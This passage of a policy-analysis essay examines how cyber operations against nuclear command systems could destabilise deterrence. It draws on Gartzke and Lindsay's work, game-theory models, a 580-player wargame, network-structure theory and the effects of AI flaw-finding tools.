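An attacker that overestimates its success can start a war for much the same reason as one with a real secret advantage, even though the target may still control most of its forces.

Lindsay rates the cyber commitment problem as plausible and overconfidence as only possible, but overconfidence seems the more likely of the two. The commitment problem requires a real advantage, so the attack has to work, whereas overconfidence requires only that leaders believe it has worked. Leaders would also find it hard to check that belief. By Lindsay's account, a cyber operation needs custom engineering for each target, and the attacker must predict how the people in the enemy's command system will compensate when equipment fails. Rehearsals can test the software but are a poor guide to what those people will do in a real nuclear crisis.

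Lindsay's *Age of Deception* (2025), a book about espionage and sabotage through computer networks, gives further grounds for this worry. According to Georgia Tech's *Associate Professor Jon Lindsay's New Book*, he argues that the complexity of cyberspace helps attackers deceive others but can also lead them to deceive themselves, and that it gives defenders chances to deceive them in return, so attackers do not simply have the upper hand. If he is right, a government should distrust reports that its hackers have secretly disabled an enemy's deterrent.

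A spy can cause escalation without intending any harm. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this the cybersecurity dilemma, adapting an older idea that a state can frighten its neighbours by trying to protect itself. In Lindsay's version, a state enters a rival's command system just to find out whether the rival's deterrent works. The answer might reassure the state and make both sides safer. But a rival that finds the intruder cannot rule out sabotage, and the Stuxnet sabotage operation began as reconnaissance.

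The rival has good reason to assume the software is meant for an attack, since a successful attack would disable its deterrent and be comparatively easy for the intruder. Even if the rival finds the software in peacetime, it will enter the next crisis more suspicious, and the intruder may never learn how the rival interpreted its spying.

Entanglement is the use of the same sensors, links or command centres for both nuclear and conventional forces. It matters most once a conventional war has begun, when each side has ordinary military reasons to attack the other's networks. In a war over Taiwan, for example, China might disrupt an American satellite that helps to intercept conventional missiles, intending only to get more of its own through. If the same satellite also warns of nuclear attack, American leaders may wonder whether China is preparing to launch one. They may also fear losing control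 of their own nuclear forces, or losing the chance to destroy Chinese missiles before launch.

Of these three paths, entanglement needs the fewest assumptions about cyber skill, because the attacker does not have to penetrate the most closely guarded nuclear systems or even want to. The step from alarm to nuclear use is harder to explain. In the working paper, Gartzke and Lindsay say that the prospect of blinding an opponent's sensors could push both the United States and China to strike early, but could also make conventional offensives harder and war less likely. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* lists entanglement among the network features that help explain how easily attackers can get in and how far an attack's effects can spread.

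### The policy advice from 2016 to 2020

A ban on cyber attacks against nuclear command would address the problem most directly, but Gartzke and Lindsay doubted in the working paper that anyone could monitor or enforce one. They also thought the United States would have strong incentives to keep preparing such attacks even if a ban served its interests. By 2019 Lindsay was arguing more bluntly that agreements to limit cyber weapons cannot be credible, because they ask states to promise not to lie, and a state that intends to lie can use that promise as cover.

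Gartzke and Lindsay put more faith in defence. They recommended adding backup communications, isolating the most critical systems and mixing different technologies so that a single flaw would not expose everything. Old equipment can help because modern hacking tools may not work on it, but it may also lack modern safeguards. In 2019 Lindsay added that backups are expensive and burden the people who run them, and that varied systems are harder to make work together. These defences can therefore make a command system safer from hackers but more prone to ordinary mistakes.

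They also wanted governments to advertise their resilience, so that an adversary would expect an attack to fail and not try one. In 2020 Lindsay called this step politically difficult. It also faces a milder form of the cyber commitment problem. A general claim that the system will survive is easy to make, and an intruder already inside may not believe it. A detailed account of the backups, however, would help an attacker find them. Even so, a public exercise in which forces keep operating after losing some of their networks could make an overconfident attacker reconsider without revealing much.

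The advice on a state's own attacks changed in emphasis. In the working paper, Gartzke and Lindsay hoped that classified studies of command systems, including the people who run them, might persuade war planners to show restraint. But they warned that the spying needed for such studies could itself alarm the adversary, and that learning about a weakness gives a government more reason to exploit it. At the very least, they wrote, the president and the secretary of defense should understand and authorize any cyber operation against foreign nuclear command, whatever its purpose, though they admitted that explaining the technical details would be hard.

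In 2020 Lindsay conceded that it might be "completely reasonable, or even desirable" to have such attack options for limiting damage if deterrence fails. He asked policymakers and commanders to weigh this benefit against the risk that having the options would make deterrence fail. This is compatible with "Thermonuclear Cyberwar," which never denied that the attacks would be useful in a nuclear war, but it leaves the decision to governments that already have reasons to want the options.

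Secrecy makes the risks harder to weigh. Lindsay notes that the United States keeps nuclear war plans and specially tailored cyber options in highly classified programmes, so the people responsible for each have difficulty coordinating. A diplomat in a crisis might not know that military planners believe they have disabled the other side's command system. Lindsay therefore recommends teaching operators, nuclear policymakers and allies about the risks in general terms, and having governments practise recognizing them in an unfolding crisis.

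### Nuclear transparency after New START

Gartzke and Lindsay concluded in the working paper that nuclear stability requires more transparency, but the United States and Russia now have less. Their New START treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, required regular exchanges of data and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the United States responded by withholding its own data, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

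Satellites can still count missile silos, bombers and submarines in port, but not the warheads inside a missile. Losing the warhead counts matters only modestly for the 2017 argument, since each government still knows that the other could destroy its country. The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means that the other used to check compliance. This was much narrower than a ban on attacking nuclear command, but it legally restrained each side from blinding its nuclear rival until the treaty ended.

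New START never covered the rivalries that Gartzke and Lindsay consider more dangerous. North Korea displays its missiles in parades and tests but accepts no inspections. Lindsay's 2019 table lists 280 Chinese warheads, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated 600 or more by January 2025. Chinese leaders have published little about how large a force they intend to build. The growth makes a disarming attack on China harder, and the secrecy leaves American planners less certain what they would have to disable.

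## Models, wargames and network studies, 2018 to 2026

Gartzke and Lindsay argued mostly from theory, because governments keep any cyber attacks on nuclear command secret and researchers have no collection of real cases to analyse. Since 2018 others have tried to make up for the lack of cases with game theory, wargames and the study of networks.

### Formal models

In 2018 analysts applied the argument to "left-of-launch" missile defence, which uses hacking or electronic warfare to disable an enemy's missiles before launch. Suppose the United States would rather make concessions to North Korea than fight it, and North Korea knows this. The United States then secretly finds a way to disable North Korea's missiles and now prefers to fight. North Korea still expects concessions, so it stays defiant and provokes an attack. The analysts thought deterrence was far more likely to fail if the United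 States developed the capability in secret.

*A Cyber-Nuclear Deterrence Game* (Soper, 2019) models a game of Chicken in which both players can make pre-emptive cyber attacks on each other's NC3. In one version each player knows how capable the other is, and in two others neither does. When both have advanced cyber capabilities, conflict becomes more likely in every version. When only one does and both know it, the imbalance is stabilizing, because the stronger player has the resolve to stand firm. When the players are unsure of each other's capabilities, an imbalance can make the crisis safer or more dangerous, depending on their initial beliefs.

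The earlier worked example helps to explain this, because disabling the other side's NC3 made war less harmful to the attacker than yielding. If both players can do this, each does better by standing firm whatever the other does, so they fight even though neither has misjudged the other. If only one can, and the other knows it and cannot repair the weakness in time, the weaker player yields because war would be much worse for it.

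Soper's result for two strong players is harder to reconcile with Gartzke and Lindsay's ranking of rivalries, which treats a pair of strong states as the safest. They expected strong states to be good at both defence and attack, so that few attacks would succeed. If offence has become stronger than defence on both sides, Soper's model suggests that the United States and Russia face more risk than the ranking implies.

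### A wargame with 580 players

People in a crisis may behave differently from the calculating players in a model. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. The teams played online and at universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory. The players ranged from students to senior officials. About 15 per cent described themselves as cyber experts and 16 per cent as nuclear experts.

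Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State. In the first scenario, an equally powerful neighbour, Other State, stirs up an uprising in a disputed region, takes control of it and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. In the second, Other State invades Our State, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 kinds of action, and their members then answered surveys individually.

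The organizers randomly gave each team one of four starting positions: an "exploit" for attacking Other State's NC3, a vulnerability in the team's own NC3 that Other State could exploit, both, or neither. The exploit had a high probability of success and would cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams with a vulnerability read almost the same description of what Other State could do to them, and learned that it was unclear how to fix the problem.

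Schneider and colleagues deliberately chose such a powerful attack because, if even this had made no difference to the players, the researchers could have concluded that cyber attacks on nuclear command matter little in a crisis. They acknowledge that a real attack is unlikely to work so well unless the target has a highly centralized command system with very few backups. The game therefore assumes the nearly disarming attack that the most extreme version of the 2017 argument needs.

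| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploit only** | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| **Exploit and vulnerability** | 38% | About half the exploit-only rate | 92% | 11% |
| **Vulnerability only** | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| **Neither** | 28% | – | – | 0% |

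No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive military moves, and hoped to return to the status quo. In the second, 85 per cent of teams ordered air attacks and 81 per cent put their nuclear forces on alert, but only nine of 97 used nuclear weapons.

All nine had an exploit, compared with about half of all teams. If the exploit made no difference, the probability of this would be roughly 1 in 500. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence, because it reflects a difference of only a few teams. Teams with a nuclear expert were no less likely to use nuclear weapons.

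The exploit also encouraged counterforce. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote explicitly about destroying or disabling Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to do so with the cyber attack alone, and 19 planned to combine it with other attacks, such as air strikes or special forces raids. The other four planned no cyber attack, and none of those four had an exploit. One team with only an exploit planned to hack Other State's command system, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, retake the lost territory and force it to surrender.

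Many players regarded the cyber attack as less escalatory than other options because it was covert and might be hard to trace. Their own vulnerability did little to hold them back once the crisis had become severe. In the first scenario, some teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability didn't use their exploit because they were vulnerable, but in the second, several such teams used it for the same reason. One assumed that its command system was already compromised and hoped that attacking first would buy time.

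Schneider and colleagues attribute much of this to overconfidence. But the organizers had told teams that the exploit would probably work, so a team that relied on it was partly just believing its briefing. Teams without an exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence, because a little over 30 per cent of them still included a cyber attack on Other State's NC3 in their second plan, though nothing in their briefing suggested that they could carry one out. Many teams with a vulnerability also discounted it, planning to patch it or to demonstrate that their systems were resilient, although the briefing gave them no way to do either.

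### Restraint and delegation among the vulnerable

Teams that knew about a weakness in their own NC3 mostly became more cautious. Among players whose team had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability led to nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their weapons would work at all. In the second scenario, these teams were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert.

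In the wargame, no team's plan linked nuclear use to fear of a cyber vulnerability. Only one vulnerable team had a majority of players who said that the weakness had encouraged nuclear use, and that team also had an exploit. These results are evidence against the common assumption that leaders who fear they have lost their second strike may be tempted to use their weapons first. *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns of this danger.

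The vulnerability led many teams to loosen control of their weapons by predelegating launch authority or automating the decision to launch. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability authorized lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to tell Other State. Another team proposed to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on its own if Other State attacked with nuclear weapons or if Our State lost the war.

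Like North Korea's 2022 law, these plans make an attack on the command system less useful to an enemy but raise the risk of launching by mistake. Schneider and colleagues give examples of this response but do not measure how much it raises that risk.

### What the wargame tests

Schneider and colleagues say that the link between exploits and counterforce plans points to Gartzke and Lindsay's cyber commitment problem. That problem arises because most cyber operations stop working once the attacker reveals them. The passage they quote to explain it describes a different situation, a "window of opportunity" in which a state backs up a cyber operation with visible military threats before its advantage disappears. The matching passage in the working paper is about coercing a target that has detected an attack but cannot yet mitigate it, and refers to operations that still work after the attacker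 reveals them.

In the game, teams with an exploit planned more aggressive campaigns, and a minority used nuclear weapons. This supports one half of the commitment problem, the claim that a state with a secret advantage will be less willing to back down, at least when people believe they hold a nearly disarming weapon.

The other half concerns a target that stands firm because it doesn't know about the attack. The vulnerable teams knew, so they correspond to the "detected but not mitigated" row in the working paper's table of outcomes. Their restraint supports Gartzke and Lindsay's view that a government which discovers such a weakness has a reason to compromise. These teams had only received intelligence warnings of a possible attack, though, and a government whose launch network failed during a crisis might react less calmly.

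An unaware target would believe its command system was safe, as did the teams with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability. Putting one of those teams against a team with an exploit would have tested the commitment problem more directly. Instead, the organizers gave each team a written scenario with no live opponent, and the events of the second scenario did not depend on the team's choices in the first. This made the results easier to compare, but no team had to guess whether a real adversary would yield, as states must in a brinkmanship crisis.

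In other designs, players face opponents. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes one, Tantalus, which covers cyber, nuclear and conventional operations. Players choose an action, receive threats from the other players, and can change their minds before acting. A game like this could show whether a player with a secret exploit ignores threats that would deter a player without one.

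The two states were also equals, whereas Gartzke and Lindsay expect the most danger when a strong cyber power faces a weak nuclear state. In the surveys, at least 40 per cent of respondents said they would have used cyber operations more against a stronger or weaker adversary. This suggests that inequality would make cyber operations more common, but it does not show whether nuclear use would follow.

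How many governments would be unaware is a separate question. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, recommends that American doctrine assume someone will inevitably compromise NC3. Leaders who took this assumption seriously would be less prone to false confidence, and in the earlier worked example even modest suspicion made the target back down. But a president who assumed NC3 was compromised still wouldn't know which links had failed on a given day.

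### Network structure

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the wargame study, writes that far too much of the literature relies on unfounded hypotheses about what cyber attacks can do and how nuclear decision-makers would respond. The resulting claims contradict each other. For example, some scholars expect uncertainty about cyber vulnerabilities to provoke pre-emptive strikes, while others expect it to produce restraint.

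She argues that much depends on the shape of the network under attack. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors or command centres, and the links between them. If a few large hubs handle most of the traffic, losing one or two can bring down the whole system. A network of many small nodes with several routes between them can lose a large number of nodes and keep working. Governments may still prefer hubs for their efficiency and because they make strict control of nuclear weapons easier.

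Her second variable is entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces. She uses both variables to predict whether nuclear use is most likely to be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. Deliberate use is part of a government's strategy. In inadvertent use, a government also decides to use nuclear weapons, but it does so because a conventional war has threatened its nuclear forces or because it has misread an attack. Accidental use happens without any such decision, for instance through a misunderstood order.

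| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear and conventional networks separate** | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |
| **Nuclear and conventional networks entangled** | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |

Separate, centralized networks are attractive targets for deliberate attack because the attacker can be fairly sure what it is hitting and how much damage it will do. This suggests that the 2017 argument applies better to these networks than to networks with many routes. An attacker that stands firm because of a secret advantage has to believe that the advantage is large and will last through the crisis. It has less reason to believe this when the network has many routes, even if it has broken into part of the system.

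A nuclear force's warning network and its weapons can have different structures. Modern warning networks draw on so many sensors that an attacker would need separate ways into a large share of them to blind the system. But many countries have reduced the number and variety of their bombers, missiles and submarines. A flaw in a component that many weapons share, such as a chip or a navigation system, could affect a whole arsenal, though planting one could take years of work in the supply chain.

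Command centres are the most centralized part of NC3, because governments deliberately let very few people order a launch. According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, they are the most dangerous cyber targets and the ones an attacker is least likely to reach. An intruder would need to physically access cables on the target's territory or intercept encrypted radio and satellite signals. Lindsay likewise wrote in 2019 that the difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 and covert control over it "cannot be overstated".

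Schneider's predictions are hypotheses. She derives them from network theory, illustrates them mainly with American systems, and has no record of attacks on nuclear networks to check them against. But they are more specific than a general warning about cyber risk, and a wargame could test them by giving teams exploits to use against networks with different structures.

Like Gartzke and Lindsay, she recommends backups, in her case overlapping command and warning centres. Defending the existing centres better would cost less but is risky, because a government can't easily prove that its defenders will keep attackers out. If the extra centres also carry conventional traffic, they could reduce the risk of deliberate attack but increase the risk of accidents.

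### Artificial intelligence

AI already matters to nuclear warning because governments can use machine learning to combine readings from many sensors, which helps them follow events after losing some sensors and discard readings that don't fit. But the analysis takes place in large data centres, and an intruder who altered the data there could mislead everyone who relied on it. As the algorithms become more complex, their operators understand them less, so even a small manipulation might lead the operators to distrust the whole system. Schneider thinks that attacks on data are more likely than attacks that shut down a command centre, and that data attacks could lead to accidental nuclear use.

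AI tools that find and repair software flaws are more directly relevant to the 2017 argument because they affect all three conditions in the working paper's table: compromise, detection and mitigation. CSIS expects AI to increase the risk of disabling attacks on nuclear systems. That may be right, but the same tools help defenders, and attackers and defenders mostly use them on public software, which differs from nuclear command systems.

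Attackers can study a copy of public software at leisure, and a published patch can show them where the flaw was. They then race to reach machines whose owners haven't installed it. The software in a nuclear command system is often specialized and secret, and the network may not be connected to the internet. An AI tool can't search code that its user doesn't have, and an attacker who finds a flaw still needs a way in, so better flaw-finding removes only one obstacle. Isolation doesn't fully protect a network, however. Stuxnet reached isolated Iranian computers, possibly on an employee's USB drive.

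The defender has the code and can search all of it for weaknesses, but repairs may be slow. A faulty update could block a valid launch order or weaken a safeguard against an unauthorized one, so engineers have to test for both. Isolated equipment is also harder to update. AI might therefore help a government find weaknesses in its command system much faster than the government can safely fix them.

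Better detection would make an unnoticed attack, the most dangerous case in the 2017 argument, less likely. Faster repair would have mixed effects. If repairs took hours instead of months, an attacker that revealed its operation would have little time to bargain. It would therefore have more reason to keep the operation secret, which would worsen the cyber commitment problem. Its hidden access would also be less reliable, because the target might fix the vulnerability during routine maintenance without knowing anyone had used it. The attacker could then enter a crisis relying on an advantage it had already lost, and the wargame suggests that many leaders would trust such access despite this risk.
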